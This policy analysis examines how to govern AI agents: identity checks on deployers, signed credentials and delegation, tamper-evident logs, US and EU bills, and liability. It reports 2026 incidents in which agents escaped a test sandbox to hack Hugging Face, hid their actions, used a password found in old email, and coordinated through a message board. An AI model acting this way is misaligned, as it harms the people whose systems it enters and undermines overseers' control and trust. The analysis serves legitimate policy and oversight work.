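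The number of reports is reliable. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, lists 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.8 million of suspicious activity. Most of the rest concern foreign accounts. About three-quarters of the total are therefore reports of large cash transactions, which are filed whether or not anyone finds the transaction suspicious.

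The $59 billion comes from Forrester's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance* (2023), a survey of 160 managers in the United States and Canada commissioned by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services. Forrester multiplied the average cost the managers reported by the number of institutions. The result covers all work on financial crime, so it overstates the cost of the reports alone, and the sample is small for such a large total.

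The IRS had not published the number of investigations for 2025, so Anthony used 2,631, an average from earlier years. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, 11.7% of investigations began with a report under the act, which would be about 308 of the 2,631. Anthony's figure of 275 matches only the 89.3% of these that began with a suspicious activity report. The difference is small, and a bigger problem is that the figure covers one agency, while 464 agencies can search the database.

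FinCEN points to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which in the same year arrested 5,957 people linked to the reports and saw 2,795 convicted. FinCEN doesn't say how many of the FBI's cases began with a report. Anthony shows that even if a report had prompted every arrest, there would have been one arrest for roughly every 4,800 reports.

Defenders of the system answer that reports mostly help with investigations already under way. In 88.6% of the cases the IRS opened, the main subject appeared in at least one report, and its prosecutions in such cases had a 98% conviction rate. *Fighting Money Laundering with the Bank Secrecy Act*, from GAO, Congress's audit office, describes a survey of six law enforcement agencies in which more than 72% of staff had used the reports between 2015 and 2018. This is good evidence that investigators want the data, but much weaker evidence that the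 data change the outcome, because people who handle a lot of cash will appear in the database anyway and the IRS gives no conviction rate for similar cases without reports.

Anthony argues that if the reports help only after someone suspects a crime, investigators could get the same records with a warrant. He quotes a former director of FinCEN who asked the FBI how it used the data and was told it was good for finding a suspect's verified name and address, which Anthony compares to using a phone book.

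In Case B, however, a record of customers' verified names would help a lot. The investigators have a network address and a false name, and a warrant won't help them if the provider never checked who the customer was. The banking figures are therefore a strong argument against making cloud providers send millions of reports to a government office, but a much weaker one against making them verify names and keep the records until an investigator has grounds to ask for them. Verification would still be expensive. At the 11 banks whose costs the GAO studied, identity checks accounted for 29% of compliance spending and reporting for 28%.

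FinCEN's rapid response programme is a much smaller part of the system, but it is the part most like what victims of an agent would need. Victims of online fraud report a particular theft, and governments quickly pass the details to one another. In fiscal 2025, victims reported $362.6 million in losses. Foreign and domestic partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million. The programme starts with a known victim and a known transfer, so nobody has to pick out a suspicious customer from millions of ordinary ones.

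### Whether the benefit is worth the cost

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), he estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of $3 trillion, while compliance costs more than $300 billion. Pol warns that the data are poor and the findings can't be definitive. His measure also misses any crime that the rules prevented, since a fraudster who gave up because he couldn't open an account would leave no money to recover. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, also think the system is expensive and apparently far from effective, but they propose ways to improve it.

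For agents, the benefit is even harder to estimate, because nobody has a good count of how much harm anonymous deployers do. Cato's best argument against the checks is about the records labs would have to store. A log of customers' security work would show which companies were testing which systems and where the weaknesses were. Anyone who stole the log would have a list of targets, and the log would exist only because the law required it. Banks keep their records for five years, and Cato expects regulators to want something similar from labs.

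A convincing reason not to collect descriptions of the work is that an attacker who stole them could learn how to get into a hospital. Names and passport scans are also worth stealing, but they don't contain that information.

Cato also expects that researchers and journalists who know someone is recording their questions will stop asking models how attacks work, or will move to foreign and open-weight models, where no American lab can see what they ask. It gives no figures for this. Some would surely move, and open-weight models are good enough to make it easy. The effect would probably be smaller if customers only had to prove who they were and the host kept no special record of their questions.

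Large companies would also gain an advantage, since they can spread the cost of a compliance department over more customers. Cato fears that underfunded enforcement agencies will also target startups, because foreign criminals are hard to reach. Allison and Triolo describe a different concern from French experts, who warn that the American cloud proposal could strengthen American dominance of AI.

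### What a check would do in the four cases

In Case A, KYC helps to find the owner. But the plumbing supplier opened its accounts under its real name, so the provider could probably have traced the agent to the supplier without a KYC rule. The check would not have stopped the agent from using the password.

The rule is most likely to work in Case B. The criminal's false name and prepaid card would fail a document check, so he would have to buy somebody's identity, find a front company, rent from a lenient host or use a small model at home. Each of these takes time or money and may leave evidence. It would probably stop more amateurs than professionals, who can spread the cost of a false identity over many frauds.

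The architects in Case C would pass every check. Stricter sign-up might make such accounts more attractive to thieves, since a stolen account comes with a verified owner and a clean history. After the attack, investigators who followed the records would find the victims of the theft.

In Case D, the provider has the programmer's name and the address she gave two years ago. If she still reads the email account she signed up with, that is enough to reach her. If she has moved and changed her email, an investigator can start from those details, but the agent keeps running.

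### Whom to check, and when

A rule could require identity documents from every customer, only from those who spend a lot or want powerful abilities, or only from those who show warning signs.

| Design | Who shows documents | What gets through | Burden on honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Every new customer | Stolen accounts, borrowed identities | High, and providers store millions of documents |
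| Spending level | Customers who rent many GPUs | Cheap agents, orders split between providers | Low, and mostly on companies |
| Capability level | Customers who want the models or functions most useful for crime | Open-weight models that deployers run themselves | Moderate, and heaviest for security researchers |
| Warning signs | Customers whose requests or traffic look risky | Harmful agents that look ordinary | Low for most, but false alarms interrupt real work |

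Punktum dk, the Danish domain registry, comes close to checking everyone. It says that all registrants living in Denmark must identify themselves with MitID, the national electronic identity, while those abroad go through a risk assessment. Denmark can do this cheaply because its residents already have a MitID. An American provider would have to collect scans of passports and driving licences, and many of its customers would come from countries whose documents it can't easily verify.

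Requiring identity checks only above a certain level of spending would exempt nearly all customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests basing the level on the hours of advanced GPU time a customer uses in a quarter, but acknowledges that some dangerous work, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing. Most agents need very little, so spending is a reasonable trigger only for checks on people who run very large models themselves.

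A threshold based on a model's capabilities fits the risk better, and the large hosts have begun to build one. Ansari notes that Google runs a separate tier of abuse monitoring for certain models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Requiring identity documents before unlocking such a model would be close to the use of KYC that Cato accepts, though Cato has a small group of early partners in mind. The list of restricted abilities would need regular revision as open-weight models catch up.

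Checks on warning signs are the only design in the table that could help in Case C, because they can happen years after sign-up. Whether they work depends on how the provider does them. The provider should ring the phone number that the architects gave at sign-up, after making sure that nobody has changed it that week. Emailing a request for identification to the account's inbox isn't enough, because the thieves may be reading the mail.

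## Identifying agents and recording what they do

When the supplier's agent in Case A logs in to the customer's purchasing system, the customer sees only a valid password. Strict identity checks at the cloud provider and the model host would not change that. Even if the customer later learned who held the accounts there, it would not know whether a person or an agent had logged in, which of the supplier's agents it was, or what the supplier had allowed that agent to do.

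Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that when software starts making payments, banks and traders need to know who authorised an action, what limits applied and how to reconstruct it afterwards. An account shows at best who authorised the action, because many agents can share it. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) put the ratio of machine to human identities inside companies at more than 80 to 1, and Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis that found 144 to 1. Both counts include ordinary scripts and access keys as well as agents.

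### Four things that "agent identity" can mean

People use "agent identity" for four different things, and a law that requires one of them may do little to provide the others.

| Tool | What an outsider can learn from it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which running agent this is and who answers for it | Whether anyone allowed this action |
| Proof of delegated authority | Which actions somebody permitted, and until when | What else the agent is doing |
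| Register of agents | Who has signed up, and whether they are in good standing | Whether the agent making a request is the registered one |
| Action log | What the agent did, and in what order | Whether anyone had authorised it |

For a delivery van, these would be the number plate, the signed delivery order, the vehicle register and the record of its journeys.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, made an early case for several of these tools. It examined identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and considered how each would work when deployers run agents on their own machines. It also discussed how such records could threaten privacy and give power to a few companies.

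In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and another group proposed giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as one chat session, as well as to the model. They compared this to aviation, where investigators can identify a particular Boeing 747 and look up facts about all 747s. With an identifier, a victim would know whom to ask to shut down a malfunctioning agent. The group thought identifiers were most worthwhile for agents that make payments or contact people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also led by Chan, extended the idea to other shared systems, including ones for detecting and undoing harmful actions.

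*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, presents a detailed design for delegating authority to AI agents. The design builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". One signed record identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third links the two and sets out what the agent may do.

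### One transaction from start to finish

Suppose the customer in Case A lets suppliers' agents look up their own invoices, as long as each agent presents a signed credential.

The supplier's owner logs in to an identity service that already has the firm's details. She allows the agent to read the supplier's invoices in this customer's system until six o'clock on Friday, but not to approve them. The identity service writes these terms into a digital record, adds a number that identifies the agent and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the service issued the record and that nobody has altered it.

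The agent presents this credential to the purchasing system. If possession alone were enough, a thief who copied the credential could use it too. A careful design therefore gives the agent its own secret key for signing each request. The harness should hold that key and keep it out of the model's input, so that a hidden instruction in an email can't make the model reveal it.

The purchasing system checks both signatures, the expiry time and whether the credential covers the requested action. It refuses requests the credential doesn't cover, such as approving an invoice. The customer must decide which identity services to trust, since a criminal could set up one and sign anything. For each request, the system records the agent's number, the requested action, the result and the time. The supplier's harness keeps a separate log, which can also include the input the model received before it acted.

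On Wednesday the owner decides the agent is bothering customers and revokes its authority. If the purchasing system checks with the identity service before every action, the revocation takes effect at once, but whoever runs the service can then see everything the agent does there. Alternatively, the service can issue credentials that last ten minutes and stop renewing them when the owner revokes the agent's authority. An agent that acts every two seconds could still take up to 300 more actions before its last credential expired.

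Revocation ends only this permission. The agent is still running, still has access to the mailbox and can still use the password it found in the old email.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to grant the permission. The owner's nephew might have given that permission, for example. Blycha and colleagues propose an independent legal register that ties every agent to an identified person or company, as part of a larger system they designed. They list how to govern the register among their open questions.

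The logs need protection from the agents they describe, since some agents in the 2026 incidents tried to hide what they had done. One common safeguard is to store in each log entry a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so that anyone who checks the fingerprints will notice a changed line. Operators can also send a copy of the log to a machine that the agent can't write to. These measures show that nobody has changed the record since the agent made it, but not that the agent's stated reasons were its real ones.

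### When an agent starts other agents

Suppose the invoice agent starts one sub-agent to read the mailbox and another to query customers' systems. It is easiest to give both the same credential, but then the purchasing system can't tell them apart, and the owner can't stop one without stopping the other. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that agents increasingly pass instructions and credentials along like this, but that the organisations running them rarely verify the chain cryptographically or assign responsibility for it.

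A safer method gives each sub-agent its own credential, which never permits more than its parent's does. Otsuka and colleagues treat this narrowing as the central rule of delegation. To apply it, the purchasing system has to check every delegation back to the supplier. If an agent starts ten sub-agents and each of those starts ten more, the owner's revocation has to reach all 111 agents. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use that could verify a chain of several delegations.

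Sub-agents with narrow permissions can still gain abilities together that nobody meant to give them. Suppose one sub-agent is allowed to read old emails in a mailbox and another is allowed to contact customers' systems. If the first finds a password and mentions it in a note to the second, the two can now approve invoices, even though each has done roughly what its credential permits.

Agents can also influence one another without delegating anything, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board before the Hugging Face attack. Signed credentials would not have recorded how one agent's note led another to join in, but a log of what each agent read might have.

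### What existing standards cover

Otsuka and colleagues compared the main technical standards with what agents need. Most of these standards are older than today's agents or leave identity to another system.

| Standard | What it does | Main gap for agents |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Lets a user give software limited access to an account | Covers one hand-over of authority, not a chain |
| SPIFFE | Gives each running process a short-lived certificate | Carries no information about what the process may do |
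| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects agents to tools and data | Leaves identity out by design |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Lets agents find each other and share tasks | Leaves permissions to other protocols |
| OpenID Foundation's proposals for agents | Record that an agent is acting for a user, and ask the user for consent | People can't approve requests as fast as agents make them |
| eIDAS 2.0 | Provides digital identity wallets in the EU | Designed for citizens |

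In the A2A protocol, an agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities and how other agents should log in to it. The card can carry a signature, which shows that nobody has altered the card since it was signed. The signature doesn't show that the card's claims are true, because a dishonest deployer can sign false ones.

A deployer can also copy an agent's identifier by duplicating the agent along with its keys. The two agents then look identical from outside, and Otsuka and colleagues think only a link to particular hardware could prevent this.

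They identify five gaps, including the lack of any way to check that an action matches what the user meant, and conclude that engineering alone won't close them. That seems right for long chains of agents and for judging intentions, but it is too pessimistic about simple cases. In the invoice lookup described above, authority is handed over only once, which OAuth already handles well.

At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper on agent identity, and CAISI began a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Otsuka and colleagues wrote in an April review that the concept paper contained no guidance a company could implement. Kurtz and Krawiecka take the project as a sign that authoritative American standards are coming.

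Singapore already had some guidance by then. Otsuka and colleagues list a January 2026 government framework for managing agents and an October 2025 security document that covers agents with false identities.

Private companies, including the identity-verification company Vouched, have begun selling "Know Your Agent" checks, which extend know-your-customer (KYC) checks from the customer to the customer's software. A website might use one to check who runs an agent and what it is authorized to do, as well as who owns the account. Otsuka and colleagues found that the products in this market use incompatible credentials and accept different issuers, so one company may not recognize an agent that has passed another's check.

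### Warner's bill on registered agents

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June 2026. He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, and it went to the Senate commerce committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The bill is mainly about competition and consumer protection. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers to open an interface to agents that users have chosen to act for them. In return, anyone who operates or offers such an agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

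The June text covers all four tools described above. NIST would have 180 days to find or write standards for checking an agent's identity and registration, for limited and revocable permissions, and for auditable records. Users would have to be given an easy way to withdraw permission, and the platform would have to be notified promptly when they did. An agent could not pass its authority to another company's AI system without the user's specific consent, and the recipient would have the same duties. It is less clear whether that clause covers sub-agents run by the same company.

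The logging rule would require agents to keep real-time records and show them to the user on request. The user could also order the agent to delete these records, which protects an honest user's privacy but lets a user who is causing harm destroy evidence, unless the platform has kept its own log or another law requires the user to preserve the records.

The bill would not help in most of the 2026 incidents. It protects the people who use agents much more than the people whom agents affect, and it covers only very large platforms. Warner has separately asked the Treasury for rules on agents in financial services, according to Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*.

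### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. Gottheimer said, "Our bill puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*.

The bill is much more modest than that. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), it would give NIST a year to write standards for organisations with agents on their networks, and the standards would be voluntary for most of them. Federal agencies would have to comply, and companies bidding for federal contracts would come under pressure to do so. Even if Congress passed the bill this month, the standards would not be due until December 2027.

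The standards would cover a continuous inventory of agents, proof of who built and operates each one, live monitoring, and ways to withdraw an agent's access at any time, according to a release from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Axios also lists tamper-proof logs. The standards would mostly help an organisation find agents inside its own systems, such as one that an employee installed without asking. A website contacted by a stranger's agent would benefit only if the stranger had also adopted the standards.

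The release says the bill was introduced on 9 September, but in mid-September WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* still listed it among bills that sponsors had announced but not formally introduced. The bill's supporters include the security company Palo Alto Networks and the domain registrar GoDaddy, both of which could probably sell services that such standards require.

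### Will only honest deployers carry identifiers?

The criminal in Case B won't attach his real name to a fraud, so critics can argue that identifiers burden only the people who cause the least trouble. Supporters reply that services can refuse agents that have no identifier, so anyone who wants to use those services has to comply. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents.

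Refusing unregistered agents works best where somebody sets the rules for everyone. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that all belong to one organisation, agents that meet in a shared system with agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. A company can order its staff to register their agents, and a marketplace can make registration a condition of membership. On the open internet, each website has to decide whether to check for registration, and those that don't will attract the agents that other sites turn away.

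Websites would also have to recognise an agent that arrives without an identifier. Warner's bill is written for agents that use a separate entrance, as Davis Wright Tremaine point out, and doesn't address agents that operate a user's browser and appear to be the user. Otsuka and colleagues describe a HUMAN Security product that uses context to classify agents as malicious or authorised. Such classifications will sometimes be wrong, and agents will get better at passing for people.

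Refusing unidentified agents could harm people who have never used an agent. If sites do this, more deployers will disguise their agents as human visitors, and sites will ask human visitors to prove that they are human. It would then be harder to read about an illness or a bad landlord without giving a name.

Better design can reduce the loss of anonymity for people who use agents. A website needs to know that someone is responsible for an agent, but it usually doesn't need to know who. An identity service could give each site a different number for the same agent, so that sites could not combine their records. It would reveal the owner only when the law required it. The service could still connect the numbers, so a leak there would expose a great deal.

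Warner's draft would give small developers more paperwork. A student who runs an agent to manage her own shopping accounts counts as a provider and would have to register before the agent used a platform's official interface. The FTC could let her vouch for herself on a form, which would limit the burden. But a criminal could fill in the same form, and the FTC or a certification body would have up to 180 days to evaluate it.

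The power to refuse agents also lets large platforms keep out competitors. A shop that sells its own shopping agent has a reason to find fault with rival agents. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) promises that start-ups will be able to "compete on equal terms with the biggest tech companies". To that end, the draft would require platforms to publish their security standards, report each refusal made under them to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. Providers could also appeal. These protections are useful, but a platform could keep the agent out during those 14 days, and a start-up might lose customers as a result.

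Sites the bill doesn't cover would have no such duties. Many would probably accept credentials only from a few well-known issuers, which would leave anyone without those credentials with a worse version of the web. Otsuka and colleagues list a "two-tiered web" among the risks of the OpenID Foundation's approach.

Websites could avoid much of this burden by asking for identification only before certain actions. An unidentified agent could read public pages at a limited speed, but it would need a credential to move money, file an official form or publish software that other people install. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers were most worthwhile in similar cases. For some of these actions, sites would have to check people as well. Mythos 5 registered with PyPI much as any new user would, so a rule that covered only visitors who said they were agents would not have stopped it.

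### The four cases with identifiers

The credential in the worked example would not have prevented Case A. It would have stopped the agent from approving invoices through the entrance built for agents, but the agent used a password and looked like a person. The supplier's own log would be more useful afterwards, because it could help both firms work out what had happened by showing that the agent read the old email and then logged in without being instructed to.

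In Case B, the criminal would send his emails without an identifier, and the pensioners would still receive them, because email services have to accept messages from strangers. If the services started requiring credentials for automated mail, he could register his agent as an appointment-reminder service. The issuer could withdraw the credential after the first complaints, and he would then need another false identity, which would slow him down.

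An identifier could make Case C worse. If the cloud provider automatically gave a certificate to every process on its machines, the thieves' agent would receive one in the architects' name, and other companies might trust it more. An inventory of the kind in the Stop Rogue AI Act would help because it would list an agent that nobody at the practice had started. But someone there would have to read the list, and a small practice may have no one who does.

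Identifiers are most useful in Case D. If every email from the forgotten agent carried one, a website owner could report the agent to the identity service, which could contact the programmer or withdraw the agent's credential. The credential could also expire every 90 days unless she renewed it, so the agent's authority would end even if nobody complained. The emails would stop only if her email service refused to send messages for an agent with an expired credential.

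## Who answers for what an agent does

A signed credential could lead the customer in Case A back to the plumbing supplier, but it wouldn't settle whether the supplier has to pay for what its agent did. A duty of care requires people to take precautions before any harm occurs, such as checking a van's brakes or keeping an agent away from old passwords. Liability determines who pays after harm occurs. Under negligence, people pay only if they were careless, while under strict liability they pay even if they were careful. Criminal responsibility brings punishment and, according to Just Security, generally requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, as well as a wrongful act.

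In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Noam Kolt treats agents as a new version of an old problem. People who hire someone to act for them know less than the person they hired, have to leave that person some discretion, and can't be sure of their loyalty. The usual remedies are rewards, supervision and penalties. Kolt argues that these work poorly on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. The supplier can't penalize its invoice agent by cutting its pay or suing it, because the agent has no money. Kolt therefore wants liability to fall on the people and companies behind an agent. Mohanty (2026), in a working paper also titled *Governing AI Agents*, finds no settled framework for dividing that liability among them.

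### How everyone in Case A can blame someone else

Suppose the customer spends $30,000 finding out who logged in to its purchasing system and what else they saw, then bills the supplier. The supplier replies that it asked for reminder emails and that the model chose to use the password. The model's developer replies that the supplier gave the agent a mailbox full of old messages and didn't require human approval. If another company hosts the model, that company can say that it ran the model as delivered and that logging in to a purchasing system looks like ordinary office work. The cloud provider rented out a small server and never saw the content. All of them can add that the customer didn't require a second code at login.

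Each of these replies is at least partly true. Several companies could easily have prevented the login, and each had some reason to think another would.

### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 assigns duties to roles in advance. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A cloud provider that only rents out servers has neither role.

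The Act also distinguishes a general-purpose model from the system someone builds on it. An agent is a system, so the company that adds the harness and tools is its provider, and the model's developer has separate duties. If the plumbing supplier buys a finished invoice agent, the seller is the provider and the supplier is the deployer. If one of the supplier's employees assembles the agent from a free harness, the supplier is probably both, because the Act covers systems a company builds for its own use.

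The Act's heaviest duties apply when an agent is put to a high-risk use, such as sorting job applicants or judging whether a person can repay a loan. Deployers of such agents must follow the provider's instructions, have a competent person oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that year postponed them.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
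|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned uses, such as harmful manipulation | Providers and deployers | Since February 2025 |
| Document the model and help companies that build on it | Developers of general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Assess and reduce serious risks | Developers of the largest models | The same dates |
| Make clear to people that they are dealing with AI | Providers of systems that talk to people | Since August 2026 |
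| Manage risk, keep logs and ensure human oversight | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |

Developers who release open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model is one of the largest. Chasing invoices between businesses is not a high-risk use, so in Case A the Act now requires little more than a notice that the emails come from an AI system, which would not have stopped the login.

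Breaking the Act can lead to a fine, but the Act doesn't compensate victims. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Victims therefore depend on national negligence law and on the EU's rules for defective products.

### Software as a product in Europe

The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. The manufacturer is strictly liable, so the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

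Suppose a household agent deletes a family's photographs while tidying their files. The family could sue the company that sold the agent and probably the developer of the model, since the model is a component. If the companies withheld relevant evidence after a court had ordered them to disclose it, the court would presume a defect. It could also presume one if the technology made proof excessively difficult and a defect seemed likely. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts must consider a product's foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after its sale. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract. It also can't reduce what it owes the family because a hacker exploited the defect, for example to hijack the agent.

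But the directive protects only individuals. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the victim didn't use for work, but not purely financial losses. The customer in Case A has no claim under it because it is a company, and the pensioners in Case B have none because they lost only money. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any business, but a company that builds a paid agent on such software is still liable for the agent.

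### Carelessness in American law

If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, OpenAI would have had to pay even if it had hired and trained that person carefully. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that this rule doesn't cover AI agents, because they are neither employees nor legal persons. He illustrates employers' liability with a nightclub, which pays when its bouncer handles a guest too roughly at the door, but not when he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. By that test, the supplier in Case A would pay, because its agent was still doing its job when it used the password.

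Currently, the customer has to show that the supplier was careless. Blycha and colleagues argue that reported incidents have already made this kind of harm foreseeable, and that the law doesn't require anyone to foresee exactly how it will happen. The law professor Ryan Calo makes a similar point in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, saying that proving companies could have anticipated such an attack "shouldn’t be so hard now that it’s begun to happen". This argument is less persuasive for a small plumbing supplier than for an AI lab, though it gets stronger for the supplier with every incident that reaches the news.

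Evidence is the other obstacle. Weil notes that the developer holds most of it, and that nobody has settled what reasonable care means in training and containing a powerful model. He thinks it isn't clear that OpenAI acted unreasonably when it relaxed its models' safeguards for the July tests. Hugging Face has declined to sue for now, so no court is likely to decide this soon.

Contract law deals with agents more easily. Nearly every American state has adopted a uniform law that lets software form a binding contract without human review. If the invoice agent had offered the customer a discount, the supplier would probably have had to honour it. Courts have also begun to focus on the companies behind the software. Blycha and colleagues cite two cases from 2024. A Canadian tribunal rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Californian court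 let a job applicant argue that a company selling screening software had acted as the employers' agent.

California goes further with a statute that, since January 2026, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The supplier in Case A would lose its first reply there, but it could still argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else was more at fault.

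### Hacking law and the missing intruder

The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack would turn them into a confession. Prosecutors can't make that substitution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the government must show the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. A company's criminal liability also depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*.

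In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a way round this. They argue that the act's provision on recklessly causing damage could apply to a company that switches off a hacking model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to the internet. But the clause they quote applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer and then recklessly causes damage. Their best precedent has the same weakness. Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across the early internet in 1988, meant it to enter other people's computers, though not to crash them, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a sandbox.

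Johnson also quotes the attorney Elimu Kajunju, who thinks only the first company to have such an accident can say it didn't know. After several incidents, he argues, another one is at least "knowing". This argument might work against a lab that repeats the same test with the same faulty sandbox, but it stretches the meaning of "knowing" too far for a business whose agent has never misbehaved.

The most relevant judgment so far is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Perplexity sells a web browser with an agent that can shop for its user, and Amazon wanted to keep that agent out of its store. The agent runs on the user's computer, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about where to click. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers,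 and that the agent was a tool rather than a person. It lifted a lower court's order against Perplexity, and in September it refused to reconsider, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The ruling is narrow. The court left open whether a company with more control over its agent would count as accessing a site, and whether victims could sue a company like Perplexity on other grounds, such as negligence. Still, its reasoning has an odd result in Case A, where probably nobody has committed this crime. If the agent's user is the one who accesses a computer, then the supplier accessed the customer's system, but it never intended to, and the agent itself can't break the law.

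Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill in October to close that gap. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage, and developers who fail to build reasonable safeguards when they have reason to know what their agents can do, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. As MeriTalk describes it, the test for operators will be hard to apply, because software can't be reckless in the legal sense. Hawley had earlier spoken of users who deploy agents "in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, and courts know how to decide whether a person was reckless.

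*WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues against writing new laws for each technology, because such laws tend to be brittle and to protect established companies. It argues instead for relying on the general principles of property and contract that courts already apply. Those principles would help Amazon, which can set terms for its own customers, but would do less for a company like Hugging Face, which had no contract with the agents' operator and would still have to prove fault.

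### What the states are asking for

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state accuses the company of public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community, and of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about safety. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The company says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found.

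This approach avoids the question of whether anyone intended a break-in, but the penalties would be small for OpenAI. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. The state's other demands matter more. It wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled yet.

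Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT, with claims including negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case is about a chatbot, but a ruling that a model's developer is strictly liable would affect agents too. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would let people bring product liability claims over AI systems, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

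Who pays depends largely on contracts. Cloud providers and model hosts commonly cap their liability to a business customer at the fees it paid over the previous 12 months. If the supplier spends $100 a month on its agent, it could recover at most $1,200 of the customer's $30,000 from its host. The customer, which never signed that contract, could sue the host directly but would have to prove that the host was careless. An AI bill published by Senator Blackburn's office has a part on "unconscionable liability limitations", which suggests that some lawmakers want to restrict such terms.

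### Three ways to divide the bill

The simplest rule would make the deployer strictly liable. The deployer chose to use the agent, profits from it and decides what it can reach, so the deployer should pay for the harm. The deployer would then have a reason to take precautions that no court would check, such as running the agent only during office hours. Victims would know whom to sue and wouldn't need to understand the software.

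But deployers can't change the model. In Anthropic's replication of one of its incidents, newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 did, and only a developer can make that kind of improvement. Deployers would also pay when outsiders hijack their agents. And a small firm can't lose more than it has, so if the supplier is worth $200,000 and its agent could do $5 million of damage, the supplier has reason to be only as careful as a $200,000 loss would justify. Weil's own proposal puts strict liability on frontier AI companies instead, as the law does with people who keep wild animals, which stay dangerous however careful the keeper is.

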